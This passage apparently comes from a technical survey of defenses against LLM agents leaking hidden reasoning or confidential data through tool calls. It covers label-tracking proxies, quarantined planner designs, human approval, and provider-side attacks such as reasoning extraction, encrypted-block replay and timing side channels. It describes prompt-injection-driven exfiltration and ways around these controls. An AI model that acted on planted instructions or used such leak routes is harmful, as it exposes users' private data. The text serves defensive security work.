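A malicious server can collect an agent's hidden reasoning if the model copies it into a tool call. Training against planted instructions makes this less likely, and label tracking can block the call even if the model complies. ChainCaps applies the restrictions on everything in the context to whatever the model writes next, so the agent couldn't send reasoning about a contract to the unit converter if the contract's restrictions excluded that tool.

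This protection covers only text that the proxy can track. Jiang and colleagues exclude leaks through hidden model state, and ChainCaps can reset its restrictions between jobs. If the host carried an encrypted reasoning block into the next job, the model might still have access to the contract's contents after the proxy had dropped the restriction. The host should therefore discard those blocks whenever it resets the labels.

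It is safer to keep private text away from the model that plans the work. CaMeL's planning model never reads the contract, so it can't quote the contract in its reasoning. The quarantined model can, but it has no tools to send that reasoning anywhere. Passing identifiers instead of text has the same advantage. Human approval is less dependable here, because an employee might notice a page of reasoning in a call to the unit converter but miss one confidential price in a reply to a customer.

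Detectors, labels and approvals don't stop a model provider's customer from extracting the model's hidden reasoning. In EchoCoT and the replay of encrypted blocks, the attacker runs the host and can leave these controls out. The controls also don't hide the length of the reasoning or the time it takes, which Green used to recover a secret. The provider has to deal with these attacks in its API and in the model's training, where defenses apply no matter who runs the host.
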